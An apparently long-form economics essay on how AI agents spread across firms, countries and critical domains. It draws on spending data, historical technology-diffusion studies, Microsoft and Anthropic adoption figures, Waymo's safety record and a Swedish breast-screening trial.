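The top 1% spend more than 600 times as much per employee as the median firm. But between these two dates the median firm's spending grew slightly faster in percentage terms, so the relative gap stopped widening. Spending by the top 1% is volatile, and it fell 9.7% in August, which Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* attributes partly to holidays and partly to cheaper tokens, whose average price had dropped 41% since March. When prices fall that fast, a firm can use far more tokens without spending more, and it may use the extra tokens for jobs that were not worth doing at the old price.

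Most of the heaviest spenders are technology, finance and professional services firms backed by venture capitalists, who invest in young companies. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, so the dollar amounts won't apply everywhere. Still, the spending pattern and the low use per employee at large companies suggest that large firms are more likely to use AI, but some much younger firms use it more heavily.

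Even heavy users mostly direct the work themselves. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card purchases. If agents worked around the clock without supervision, Sunday's share of token use would be closer to one-seventh, or 14%.

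### Firms that start with agents

An economy can also change without any established firm reorganising, if new firms that use agents from the start take business from the old ones. A new insurer has no regional offices with three ways of approving claims. The short-term losses that McElheran and colleagues found in manufacturing were concentrated among older firms.

In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared AI-native start-ups, meaning those built around AI, with others of the same industry and age. They used companies from Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups, and a wider group of American companies that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller and had a 13% greater share of engineers. Their shares of managers and of entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Investors still valued them about as highly as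 the others.

Kim and Koning distinguish two ways AI could make teams smaller. Staff can use AI to do their existing jobs faster, or the company can build AI into what it sells. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that only the second explained the smaller teams. AI-native firms' job adverts named tools such as GitHub Copilot about 2.6 times as often as other firms' adverts, but mentioning these tools did not predict a smaller staff once the researchers accounted for other differences. FazeShift, a start-up described in *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, uses agents to resolve the unusual cases its software can't handle. Most software companies would have hired an operations department for this, but FazeShift never built one.

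This is evidence that firms can organise themselves differently around AI, but not that they will displace anyone. A valuation is investors' guess about future profits, and investors have been enthusiastic about anything to do with AI. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that these firms' hires tend to be senior, to come from elite universities and to live in Silicon Valley. A new haulage company in Ohio could not easily recruit from such a small pool.

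Being new may not make an ordinary small business adopt AI much faster, either. JPMorganChase found that small businesses founded in 2025 reached a 10% adoption rate within six months, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years. Both groups therefore reached 10% at about the same time, around 2025, which suggests that the arrival of cheap AI tools mattered more than the age of the firm.

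How fast new firms could take over depends on how much faster they grow than their industry. If they start with a share s₀ of its sales and their share grows by a fraction g each year, they reach a share s after

t = ln(s/s₀) / ln(1 + g)

years. Starting from 1%, new firms whose share grows by 30% a year reach 10% in about nine years and half the industry in about fifteen. At 60% a year they reach half in just over eight. Few firms keep growing at such rates once they are large, so these times are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

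Evidence from earlier technologies is limited and mostly concerns slow cases. For example, the least productive French cotton mills took up to about forty years to disappear. New firms could move faster in software, where they don't have to build factories. They would probably move more slowly in banking or medicine, where they need a licence, and in any trade where customers rarely change supplier.

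It is also unclear whether firms that use AI are taking business from others yet. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) linked Ramp's spending data to staff records for more than 21,000 American firms and found that employment grew by 10% at firms that adopted AI. Those firms could be starting to take business from others, or growing firms may simply have more money to spend on software. Evidence from the Census supplement is mixed, since firms that used AI in more functions performed better but were also more likely to have cut jobs because of it.

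### A lag or a lasting advantage

OpenAI's typical customers increased their tokens per user by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 over the past year, depending on the industry. At those rates, they would need two to three years to reach the current level of heavy users, who used 8.3 times as many. The same calculation for January's gap gives about one to one and a half years, so by this measure typical firms fell further behind in the first half of 2026. They could still reach today's leading level well before 2030.

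Small firms are less likely than large ones to use AI at all, probably because they are adopting it later. The delay comes largely from fixed costs, which suppliers and better agents can reduce, and adoption is still rising among firms of every size. Small firms in trades where AI does little may never adopt it. In that case, adoption among small firms would level off at a lower share because AI is less useful to some of them, as happened with hybrid corn in western Nebraska.

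The gap in how much firms use agents is more likely to last, because it depends on skills and procedures that firms can't simply buy. Some of those skills come from specialists, and in late 2025, 1% of companies had posted almost 90% of the job adverts that mentioned AI, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. But leaders in adopting earlier technologies didn't always keep their advantage. Railroads that started late switched to diesel more quickly. Similarly, firms that start using agents in 2028 may find ready-made versions of procedures that today's leaders had to invent.

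Researchers could test whether late adopters catch up by using records that AI companies already hold. They would follow the same firms over time instead of making a new ranking each month, and compare early and late adopters after the same number of months of use. If firms that adopted in 2026 give agents as much work after one year as the 2024 adopters did after two, late adopters are catching up. If the same firms stay in the top tenth year after year, and their sales per worker also rise faster than those of similar firms, their lead is lasting and reflects more than high spending on tokens.

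## Why some countries lag and by how much

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries have taken an average of 45 years to start using a new technology after its invention, based on the spread of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. This lag has been shorter for newer technologies. The paper also estimates that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

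The average lag is a poor forecast for AI agents because it covers technologies that had to be shipped from abroad. The method is more useful, because economists have extended it to separate two ways a country can fall behind. A country can get a technology late, or get it early but never use much of it.

### How to date a technology's arrival

The time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country is called the adoption lag. Records rarely show when a country got its first telephone, and a single telephone in a palace would hardly count as arrival anyway. Comin and Hobijn therefore infer the date from the later history of use. The curves that show a technology's growth in different countries have much the same shape, so economists can treat them as copies of one curve that start at different times. A simplified version is

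log Y = a + bt + c log(t − τ − D)

Y is the amount of the technology in use in year t, τ is the year it was invented, and D is the adoption lag. The trend b and the curvature c are the same in every country, while a sets the height of a country's curve.

The lag affects how quickly growth slows. The last term adds c/(t − τ − D) to yearly growth, where t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. If c is 1, this term adds 20% a year to use five years after arrival and 5% a year twenty years after. So if two countries have the same number of telephones, but this term adds 20% a year in one and 5% in the other, telephones must have arrived about 15 years later in the first country.

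This works only if the diffusion curves have the same shape. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) let the curvature vary and could not rule out a common curvature for 94% of their country-technology pairs.

### Late arrival and light use

Comin and Mestieri also measured the height of each country's curve, which they call the intensity of use. It combines how many people or firms in the country use the technology with how much each of them uses it. An earlier version of their paper (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) gives two examples. The last column of the table below converts their estimates from logarithms.

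| Technology and countries compared | Delay behind the leader | Level of use compared with the leader, relative to the size of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships, Indonesia and Britain | 131 years | about 41% |
| Personal computers, Vietnam and the United States | 11 years | about 20% |

Computers reached Vietnam much sooner after their invention than steamships reached Indonesia, but Vietnam has used them less. The same pattern holds across the 25 technologies and 139 countries in the 2017 version. The average lag was 42 years, and lags shrank most in the countries that had been slowest. But countries outside a group of 17 rich ones used technologies only 47% as intensively as that group, and the gap was wider for newer technologies.

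How much a country uses a technology can matter as much as when the technology arrives. Average income in the rich group was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the diffusion of technology explains about three-quarters of that increase. They attribute much of the nineteenth-century divergence to late arrival, and the twentieth-century divergence to differences in how intensively countries used technologies. They do not try to explain why those differences grew.

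People often measure how far behind a country is by asking when the leader was at the same level. This can confuse the two kinds of gap, because a country that uses a technology lightly will look like a later adopter than it was. Vietnam reached the 1980 American level of computer use in 1994, which makes it 14 years behind, although its curve started only 11 years after the American one.

### The most recent technologies

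In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, extend these estimates to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. They find that the average lag is 41 years and that intensity in developing countries is 53% of the level in advanced ones. The table shows some of their results.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Intensity in developing countries (advanced = 100%) |
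|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 years | 98% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Lags have shortened faster in developing countries than in advanced ones. According to the study's trend, a technology invented a century later than another arrives after a lag about 70% shorter in developing countries and 49% shorter in advanced ones. (The study's abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented since 2000, but the only two in its data are 3G and 4G, with much shorter lags.)

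The last two rows are only weak evidence that the gap in intensity has closed as well, though Fink and colleagues see a sign of convergence in digital technologies. That sign comes entirely from mobile networks, where the data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal. A village of 100 people with 4G coverage counts as 100, even if only two residents own a suitable phone. For the internet and personal computers, developing countries remained at no more than about half the intensity of advanced ones.

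New technologies can also arrive slowly. Solar power has an average lag of 56 years and electric cars 37. The lag for electric cars is counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973, and it is between 33 and 40 years in almost all of the 21 countries with usable estimates. Most of that delay came before electric cars were a practical choice anywhere, so it doesn't measure how far some countries trail others.

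Only 57% of country-technology pairs gave plausible and precise estimates. Among those, differences between technologies alone explain about 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone explain about 28%. A country's record with railways or tractors is therefore a limited guide to when it will get agents, and whether it already has what agents need is a better one.

Using an agent requires a device, an internet connection and a supplier willing to serve the customer, and nearly every country has all three. If the historical pattern continues, agents should reach almost every country within a few years, but some countries should then use them far more than others for a long time.

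### What Microsoft's figures show

The broadest international data cover generative AI in general, mostly chatbots. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts with anonymised records of activity on its own products and adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft's next report, released in September, covered 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026. Here, the Global North means the wealthy industrial countries, and the Global South means the developing ones.

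| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The ratio between adoption in the North and in the South has barely changed in a year. Microsoft describes the gap as widening and wrote in May that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points. The North gained 2.8 points between late 2025 and early 2026, and the South gained 1.3. In relative terms, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South, and in the following quarter it grew slightly faster in the South.

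The gap in adoption between two countries can widen in percentage points even when the lagging country stays the same number of years behind. Suppose two countries follow the same S-curve towards a ceiling of 80%, with the speed and midpoint of the earlier example, and one starts two years after the other. The gap between them is about 8 points in the leader's third year, 30 points in its fifth and seventh years, and 8 points again in its ninth. Near the bottom of the curve, we should expect the gap in points to grow, and we can't infer from that growth whether the South will catch up.

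The South is roughly three years behind the North. Its adoption rate rose about three points in the past year, and at that pace it would reach the North's early 2025 level in the second half of 2028. But this estimate has the same flaw as the 14-year lag for computers in Vietnam. If adoption in the South levels off at a lower share than in the North, the lag will keep growing, and the South will never reach the North's highest levels.

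The levels in Microsoft's data are much less certain than the trends. Microsoft put US adoption at 33.0% in the second quarter, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The survey by Bick and colleagues found that 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in May. Microsoft may miss use that its products don't record, and the survey may attract keen users of technology. If Microsoft misses more in countries where most people go online by phone, its figures would exaggerate the gap between North and South.

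National figures vary widely within both groups. Microsoft estimates that at least 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, compared with 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand. The United States ranks 21st, even though many of the leading models come from there.

These figures support the first half of the prediction. Generative AI reached most of the world in less than four years, sooner than any technology in the table except 4G, although a country counts as reached when only a few percent of its people use it. The figures can't fully test the second half, because Microsoft counts users and not how much they use AI. If the North has 1.8 times as many users per head and each gives AI three times as much work, total use per head is more than five times as high. User counts are more likely to understate the gap with agents than with chatbots, because one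 person can run several agents all day.

### Catching up between countries and between US states

Anthropic's usage index comes somewhat closer to measuring depth, because it counts how much people use Claude. It divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 2 means twice the average use per person. Richer countries score higher, and the poorer ones show no sign of catching up. But American states have been converging fast, and Anthropic estimated that they could reach similar levels of use per person within two to five years.

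An estimate like this comes from extending the recent rate of convergence into the future. Suppose a fraction ρ of each state's distance from the average, measured in logarithms, remains after each quarter. The number of quarters until only a tenth of the gap is left is

n = log(0.1) / log(ρ)

| Share of the gap that closes each quarter | Time until a tenth is left |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 years |
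| 11% | 4.9 years |
| 5% | 11.2 years |

Convergence in two years would mean closing about 25% of the remaining gap each quarter, and convergence in five years about 11%. At 5%, it would take more than a decade. Anthropic had only a few months of state data, and one or two slower quarters could add years to the estimate.

Random variation can also look like convergence. A small state may score low in one sample because few of its heavy users happened to be active that month. It will probably score closer to the average next time, even if nobody's habits have changed. The larger this variation, the more an estimate from two dates exaggerates the speed of catching up. One company's usage data are also an imperfect guide to overall AI use, since Claude could spread to a new state by replacing ChatGPT there.

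American states would plausibly converge faster than countries in their use of AI. Mississippi and Massachusetts share a language, a currency, federal law and most of their technology suppliers, and nearly everyone in both has electricity. They differ mainly in their industries and in how many people have heard what the tools can do, and information spreads quickly. Countries differ in many more of the complements that agents need, so convergence among American states is only weak evidence that countries will converge too.

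### Why people in some countries use AI less

The most basic obstacle is access. Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity or computing they need to use AI at all, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*.

| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
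| Recent use of generative AI (first quarter of 2026) | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing the last row by internet access gives about 31 AI users per 100 internet users in the North and 23 in the South. This reduces the ratio between North and South from 1.79 to 1.30, so internet access accounts for a little over half of the gap in logarithmic terms. The calculation is rough because Microsoft already uses internet access to estimate AI use, which builds some of the correlation into the data, and because countries with poor internet access tend to have other disadvantages. Still, it suggests that connecting more people would narrow the gap considerably but leave a substantial one.

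Language accounts for some of the rest. Models learn from text, and some languages have very little of it online. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries where such languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Developers can sometimes reduce this obstacle for a whole country at once. On a standard test of general knowledge, OpenAI's models scored about 50% in Japanese in 2023 and about 80% in 2024, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. By early 2026, the share of people using AI in Japan was 34% higher than in the first half of 2025. In South Korea it was 43% higher, after OpenAI released a model that was much better in Korean.

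Microsoft treats the models' better language ability as one of the main drivers of growth in Asia. The timing is consistent with this, but the models also improved in other respects, and new government policies took effect in Japan during the same period. Growth can also be fast because it starts from a low base. Use in Thailand grew by 36% over those months but reached only 12.4%.

Differences in industry mix would produce a gap between countries even if everyone had the same tools and skills. Suppose half of office workers use AI and 5% of everyone else does. In a country where 60% of people work in offices, 32% of workers will use AI. In a country where 20% do, 14% will, even though office workers use AI at the same rate in both. The gap will last as long as the countries have different mixes of jobs, which usually change over decades.

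Low wages may hold back agents more than chatbots. In David's account of the reaper, a farmer gained more from the machine when the workers it replaced were expensive. Suppose an agent saves an accountant ten hours a month and uses $100 of tokens. If the accountant earns $40 an hour, the firm saves $400 in wages and should buy the agent. At $5 an hour, it saves only $50 and should wait. Wages mostly don't limit chatbot use in this way because people can use chatbots for free, but suppliers charge for long agent tasks, and the price is much the same everywhere. This could be one reason why countries differ so much more in how intensively they use a technology than in when it arrives. Microsoft finds that the gap in AI use becomes much wider below an income of about $20,000 per person. That fits this explanation, but poor infrastructure would produce the same pattern.

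Falling prices would therefore help poorer countries most. If the agent did the same task for $25, both firms would gain from using it. Wages can also understate what an agent is worth where experts are scarce. A small exporter in a town with no trade lawyer may value the agent's advice more than a firm in London would.

### Access to chips and models

Few countries have large AI data centres, but most don't need one to use agents. A firm in Nairobi can send its work to a model running in Ireland, much as it can use a search engine without owning the servers. A shortage of chips at home limits the use of agents if foreign suppliers can't or won't serve the country, or if its government insists on keeping data within its borders.

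China is the most important case. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The constraint is chips rather than electricity, which China has in plenty. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't measure either country's total capacity, because China could spread its chips over many smaller centres. But low chip output would limit those centres too.

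Chinese companies could get round part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this harder. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month, advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences the US government grants and how well it can trace who is using data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

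A shortage of computing power should limit how much people use AI more than how many people use it. In the earlier example, a chatbot's answer took 500 tokens and an agent's task took 100,000, so the computing power needed for one task could answer 200 questions. A country with few chips might therefore have chatbots on nearly every phone but be unable to run agents for most of its firms. Because Microsoft's figures count only users, that country would appear in them to have caught up.

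## When agents reach critical domains

A hospital can have good reasons not to let an agent change a prescription, even if it has all the computing power it needs and every doctor has a chatbot on their phone. Medicine is a critical domain, a field where an error can kill people or disrupt essential services. Other critical domains include transport, power, finance and defence.

Organisations in these fields face the same obstacles as any other firm, and three more. An agent has to be reliable enough that they can tolerate its remaining errors. Somebody, usually a regulator, has to approve its use, and somebody has to be liable for the harm it does. The agent also has to work with old equipment and records systems that the organisation can't shut down, even for a weekend, to replace. Any one of these can stop a project. For example, a hospital might have an excellent agent and a regulator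 willing to approve it, but a records system that doesn't let outside software write to a patient's file.

### How small error rates add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance that it finishes n steps without an error is

R = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
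| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails about two in five 50-step tasks. At 99.9%, it fails about one in twenty, which might be acceptable for booking travel. A hospital that gave it 1,000 such tasks a day would have errors in about 49 of them.

Checking changes the sum a great deal. Suppose someone catches and corrects a share c of the errors before they do harm. Then

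R = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a check catches 90% of its errors, it completes 95% of its 50-step tasks correctly. The check therefore improves the completion rate as much as cutting the agent's own error rate by 90% would.

This works only where there is time to correct the error, as there is with a wrong address but not with a wrong injection. If 5 of the 50 steps are irreversible, and the agent or a colleague always repairs mistakes in the other 45, the success rate is again about 95%. The hospital also knows which five steps need a person's attention.

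If a second copy of the same model checks the work, it may miss the same errors that the first copy made. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will interrupt a 50-step task two or three times on average, and busy staff may start to ignore it. Errors may also cluster in difficult cases instead of occurring at random. In the extreme case, an agent that gets 99% of steps right could finish 99% of its tasks and fail completely at the rest. Such an agent would suit a hospital well if the hospital could recognise the difficult cases beforehand.

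Showing that an agent is reliable takes longer than making it reliable. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below f, an evaluator needs about 3/f trials with no failures. That means 3,000 trials for a rate of one in a thousand, and three million for one in a million. Copies of an agent can run many trials at once on old records, but the results can be misleading.

### Whether safety keeps diffusion slow

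Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, think it will spread especially slowly where errors are dangerous. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is for developers to foresee every situation in which it might be used.

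Another possible explanation is that complex models predict such things hardly any better than simple ones, in which case courts and insurers lost little by keeping the old methods. The list also covers only predictions about individuals, so it is an indirect guide to agents that write letters or run equipment.

The essay's best example of a hidden danger is a tool from Epic, an American medical-records company, that warned doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The tool could therefore identify sepsis in old records from its treatment, but on the ward a warning is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis.

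The tool predates the language models that agents run on, and this example doesn't show how well today's sepsis tools work. But evaluators could repeat the mistake with an agent. If they ask it to diagnose patients from completed files, it may find the answer in a letter written a week later.

Regulators enforce many of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such rules may be too burdensome, and cite credible concerns about "runaway bureaucracy". Slow diffusion can also cause harm, because patients can die before regulators approve a useful tool.

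Finance is an awkward case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Automated trading was already widespread by the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and it may have helped cause the crash. Regulators added new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading, only afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor use the episode to show that governments can regulate dangerous uses as they appear. But it also shows that automation can take over operations in a critical domain before the safeguards exist, at least where profits are large and no one has to approve each system in public.

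### Driverless cars

Driverless cars act without asking anyone to approve each step and have a long public record, though they aren't agents in the sense of systems that work with files and software. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin, on a limited scale, in 2024.

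The project therefore took eleven years to become a public service. (Narayanan and Kapoor say the whole process took more than two decades, which presumably includes earlier research.) Growth since then has been much faster. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver from 2021 to 2024, the period IIHS studied. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271 million, so they drove more than 200 million miles in the following eighteen months, at over ten times the earlier yearly rate.

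Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Most are in California, where it gave about 357,000 a week in September, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo drove nearly half its miles there without a passenger, so cost, as well as safety, may limit its growth. It also still does a tiny share of driving. In the places and years IIHS studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every mile a Waymo car drove itself.

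Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, and IIHS has made one of its own.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes that injured someone | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | |
| Crashes a person would typically report to police | | 68% fewer |

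Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and it chose how to estimate the human crash rate. For example, it raises the human rate because roughly a third of injury crashes are never reported to police. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the adjusted human rate of 3.77. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%, so Waymo's conclusion doesn't depend on that choice.

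The independent figures also support it, although IIHS had to rely on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily and judge for itself which crashes people would have reported. Its estimates vary by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The improvement was largest where the outcome depended most on Waymo's own driving. According to the underlying paper, *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

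Neither analysis covers other companies, which don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that no vehicles collided.

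Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere else too. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the halt was the second of the year and that 15 metropolitan areas have driverless rides. California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. By the end of November, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

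Banning a driver with such a good record can make sense even when nobody was hurt, because a flaw in Waymo's software may be present in every car that runs it. A person who misreads a road closure is only one bad driver, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure. A low average crash rate is also weak evidence of safety in situations that are rare in the data or, like freeway driving, missing from the comparison. The same problem would arise if thousands of hospitals used one agent, though a single correction could reach them all.

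Proving that a technology is safe takes time, even when it works. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Under the 3/f rule, where f is the human crash rate, a company's cars would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash for it to be 95% confident that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars that each drove 40,000 miles a year would take about three and a half years to cover that distance.

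Driverless cars support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that diffusion takes a long time to start. The cars are weaker evidence that diffusion stays slow after approval, because Waymo's mileage grew quickly once the service was established. The freeway ban shows that a regulator can withdraw part of an approval at short notice, so growth may not be steady.

### Breast screening

AI has faced an easier test in breast screening, because a radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis. This makes the AI a decision-support tool rather than an agent. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the AI arm, software estimated the risk of cancer in each scan, sent high-risk scans to two radiologists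 and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists information to help them decide.

The researchers' interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the researchers presented it only as evidence that AI support had not made detection worse. A later analysis found a clearer difference, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

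| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (implied) | about 1.6 | about 1.8 |
| Reading workload | 56 | 100 |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The third row follows from the two above it. If screening found 6.4 cancers and these were 80.5% of the total, doctors must have diagnosed about 1.6 later.

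The workload fell by 44%, from two readings per scan to about 1.1, so roughly seven scans in eight had only one human reader.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the rise in detection. With AI support, screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, or 12%, and that drop could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but it can also lead to treatment for a tumour that would never have done harm. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra tumours were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

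Health systems have begun to use AI outside trials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied its use in Germany's national programme and explains why AI might be useful there: two radiologists normally read every scan, there are too few radiologists, and new guidelines recommend screening both younger and older women. The European panel cites other studies without random assignment in which detection rose by 17 or 18%, close to the gain in the Swedish interim analysis. Radiologists in such studies may choose when to rely on the AI, so those gains are weaker evidence than the trial's.

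In Britain, researchers tested a Google system in the National Health Service, first on 115,973 old mammograms and then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, where its readings did not affect anyone's care. On the old mammograms, it found more cancers than the first human reader, and using it in place of the second reader cut reading time by 32% in a simulation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the system also ran successfully at the 12 sites, but the data there differed from the old data and the researchers had to recalibrate the system.

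Recalibration is a good example of the work needed to fit AI into an existing system. The software gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose a hospital sets the threshold so that it flags 6% of healthy women, and a different type of scanner then raises every score slightly. The same threshold might now flag 9%, or 300 more false alarms per 10,000 healthy women. The hospital has to notice the change, correct it, and check again whenever it replaces a scanner or updates the software.

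Radiology also shows why a capable system may not replace the people who do the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, apparently not because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. If reading takes 44% less work, the same radiologists can read about 1.8 times as many scans. Health systems could use that extra capacity because they are short of radiologists and have more women to screen.

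AI could spread in breast screening because a qualified person remained in charge and the law on who is responsible for a diagnosis could stay mostly unchanged. An agent that sent women home without a human reading their scans would have to meet a much higher standard.

### Office work and control of operations

A hospital can start using agents without involving them in patient care. Hospitals, banks and power companies use the same office software as everyone else, and when suppliers add agents to it, the usual purchasing and security reviews may be the only obstacles to adoption. How much this matters depends on what the organisation lets the agents do.

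| Organisation | Example of office work | Example of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Draft a letter about a missed appointment | Change a drug dose |
| Bank | Summarise a new regulation | Release a payment |
| Power company | Write up a maintenance visit | Disconnect part of the grid |
| Army | Order spare parts | Choose a target |

Pilots fall between the two columns. In some, an agent proposes an action and a person decides. In others, the agent works alongside the staff and nobody acts on its answers. The British mammography test was of the second kind, although its software was not an agent. A pilot lets an organisation measure errors on current cases before they can hurt anyone, but it can't show how staff will behave once they stop checking carefully.

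Surveys of AI adoption don't separate office work from control of operations. More than half of very large American finance firms use AI, but it's possible that hardly any of them let an agent release payments.

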